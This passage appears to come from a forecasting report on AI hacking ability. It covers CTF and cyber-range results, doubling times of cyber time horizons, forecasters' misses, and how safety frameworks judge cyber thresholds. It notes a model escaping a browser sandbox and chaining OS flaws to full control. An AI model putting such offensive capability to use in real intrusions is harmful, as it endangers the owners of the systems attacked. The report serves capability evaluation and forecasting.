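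The Zero Energy results were harder to foresee. The same calculation gives a horizon of about 10 to 24 hours by December 2026, but no horizon could have shown whether a model would find a way into a hardened network with no planted route. A smooth trend also would not have predicted the gap AISI found there between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models.

### How published forecasts did

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question concerned the best Cybench score at the end of 2025. The best score at the time of the survey was 35%, and the median forecast was 62%. The actual result was 82%, a rise of 47 points rather than the predicted 27.

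Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and that their median forecasts on most of the other benchmarks were close to the outcomes. Based on a few dozen explanations from respondents, it suggests that the Cybench forecast missed because some respondents reasoned from how hard the challenges seemed instead of extending the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. But extending a trend can also give too high a figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome about 81%.

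*Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, used contest tasks more carefully. Dean projected Cybench scores and derived from them a "hacking horizon", the length of task an AI could complete half the time, measured by how long it would take a team of five top professionals. The derivation included a discount because Dean judged CTF problems significantly easier than the average real hacking task. The scenario had AI reaching superhuman cybersecurity ability in 2027. The 2026 range results fit that timeline better than a forecast that treated the failures of spring 2025 as a lasting limit, but they don't establish the timeline.

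Forecasters had clearer warning by November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview completed the range. That month, Peters noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80% on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, and 76% on OpenAI's own CTF test. GPT-5 had scored 40% and 27% in August, so scores had roughly doubled on real software and nearly tripled on puzzles.

### Trends in cyber time horizons

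Estimates of how fast cyber time horizons grow vary about twofold, mostly according to the period they cover.

| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
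| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The choice of estimate greatly affects a forecast. Over 18 months, a doubling time of 9.8 months multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 14. Estimates from more recent periods are probably the better guide, since AISI and Lyptus both found that growth had accelerated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of eight months for some areas of AI performance, so a reader who relied on it would soon have had an outdated figure.

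When AISI left out each model in turn, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure from METR's software results, 4.2 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of faster growth. Epoch AI used an index of about 15 cyber benchmarks to estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Using the same index, it estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

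Forecasters shouldn't mix time horizons from different studies. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The Lyptus figures of 3.1 and 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex use a 50% success rate and different limits, so most of the apparent gap between the two models may come from the difference in methods.

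*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's software data, argues that a full curve of success against task length is a more complete summary than the 50% point. Suppose two models share a four-hour horizon at 50%, but a is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Under the formula above, their horizons at 80% are one hour and 15 minutes, respectively. The second model would be much less reliable on the short steps that make up a long attack. The reanalysis also found that the time humans take on a task tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, but with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so trends through that range should be read with extra caution.

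The strongest models of spring 2026 had already outgrown AISI's longest tasks, so for current models its published horizons are better read as minimums.

### What safety frameworks use

Developers' safety frameworks define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the evidence for cyber thresholds comes mainly from fixed tests and expert assessments. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, it cited public and private benchmarks, including the rebuilt ExploitBench, and expert tests of the model on hardened software, but no contest placement. In the expert tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

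Safety assessments do use CTF challenges, but as stored tasks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used them, along with a test of autonomous attacks, to sort 18 models into green, yellow and red zones. In July 2025, none of the models crossed the yellow line, the lab's early-warning level for cyber offence. OpenAI's announcement came only 14 months later, which suggests that such an assessment can quickly go out of date, although the two frameworks use different thresholds.

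Epoch AI's list of benchmarks shows what else developers report, and none of it is a ranking against human teams. OpenAI publishes results on university CTF challenges, web applications with known flaws and 15 internal cyber ranges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's multi-stage test. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on it, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

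The scoring rules in these documents need as much attention as those of a contest. OpenAI counts a CTF challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the challenge about 72% of the time under this rule. The rule is sensible for a safety threshold, since attackers can retry, but its scores can't be compared with scores from single attempts.

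One reason to leave ranks out of a threshold is that a rank depends on who else enters, as well as on what the model can do. Another is that developers can repeat a fixed test on every new version with the safeguards off, which a live contest rarely allows. Petrov and Volkov nevertheless suggest using contests to reveal abilities that a developer's own tests have missed. If outside teams get a model to solve challenges that it failed in the laboratory, the developer's elicitation was too weak, whatever the model's rank.

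Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025. Slater's firm sells AI-based testing and has an interest in that view, but near-perfect scores on AISI's tasks support it. When more and less able models all score close to 100%, the likelihood ratio of a high score is close to one, as it is for a top-5% finish in an easy contest.

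### Evidence ranked by weight

The kinds of success below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest as evidence that a model could complete a real intrusion unaided.

1. Repeated success on a network that people are actively defending.
2. A real intrusion with logs that show which decisions the agent made.
3. Repeated success on a hardened network with no planted route, or working attacks on current, well-protected products.
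4. Valid findings on a live network, alongside professionals working under the same rules.
5. Repeated success on an undefended range with a planted route.
6. Success on new tasks that the model can't have seen, with every attempt published.
7. A high, unaided finish in a hard final, where the other teams' use of AI is known.
8. A high rank on a bug bounty leaderboard, which counts for more if it covers only severe flaws.
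9. A high finish in an easy open contest, or a high score on an old benchmark.
10. A temporary peak rank, or a placement with undisclosed human help.

The order would depend on the question. A controlled comparison of novices with and without a model would come first if the forecaster wanted to know whether the model makes novices more dangerous.

### Questions to ask about a new placement

A forecaster who can't find answers to most of these questions should keep the estimate close to where it was.

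- Which specific ability is the placement supposed to demonstrate, and how often would a model without it do as well?
- How many contests did the entrant try, and did it publish all the results?
- How did an older model perform with the same harness?
- What did people do between the start and the last flag?
- Which version of the model competed, with what budget and how many attempts?
- Were the challenges new, and do the logs show a genuine attack behind each flag?
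- How many of the teams it beat were skilled and trying, and how many used AI themselves?
- Did it solve anything that other teams with similar models could not?
- If it finished low, was the obstacle a refusal, a missing tool, the time limit or the problem itself?
- How much better is the result than a comparable entry achieved six months earlier?
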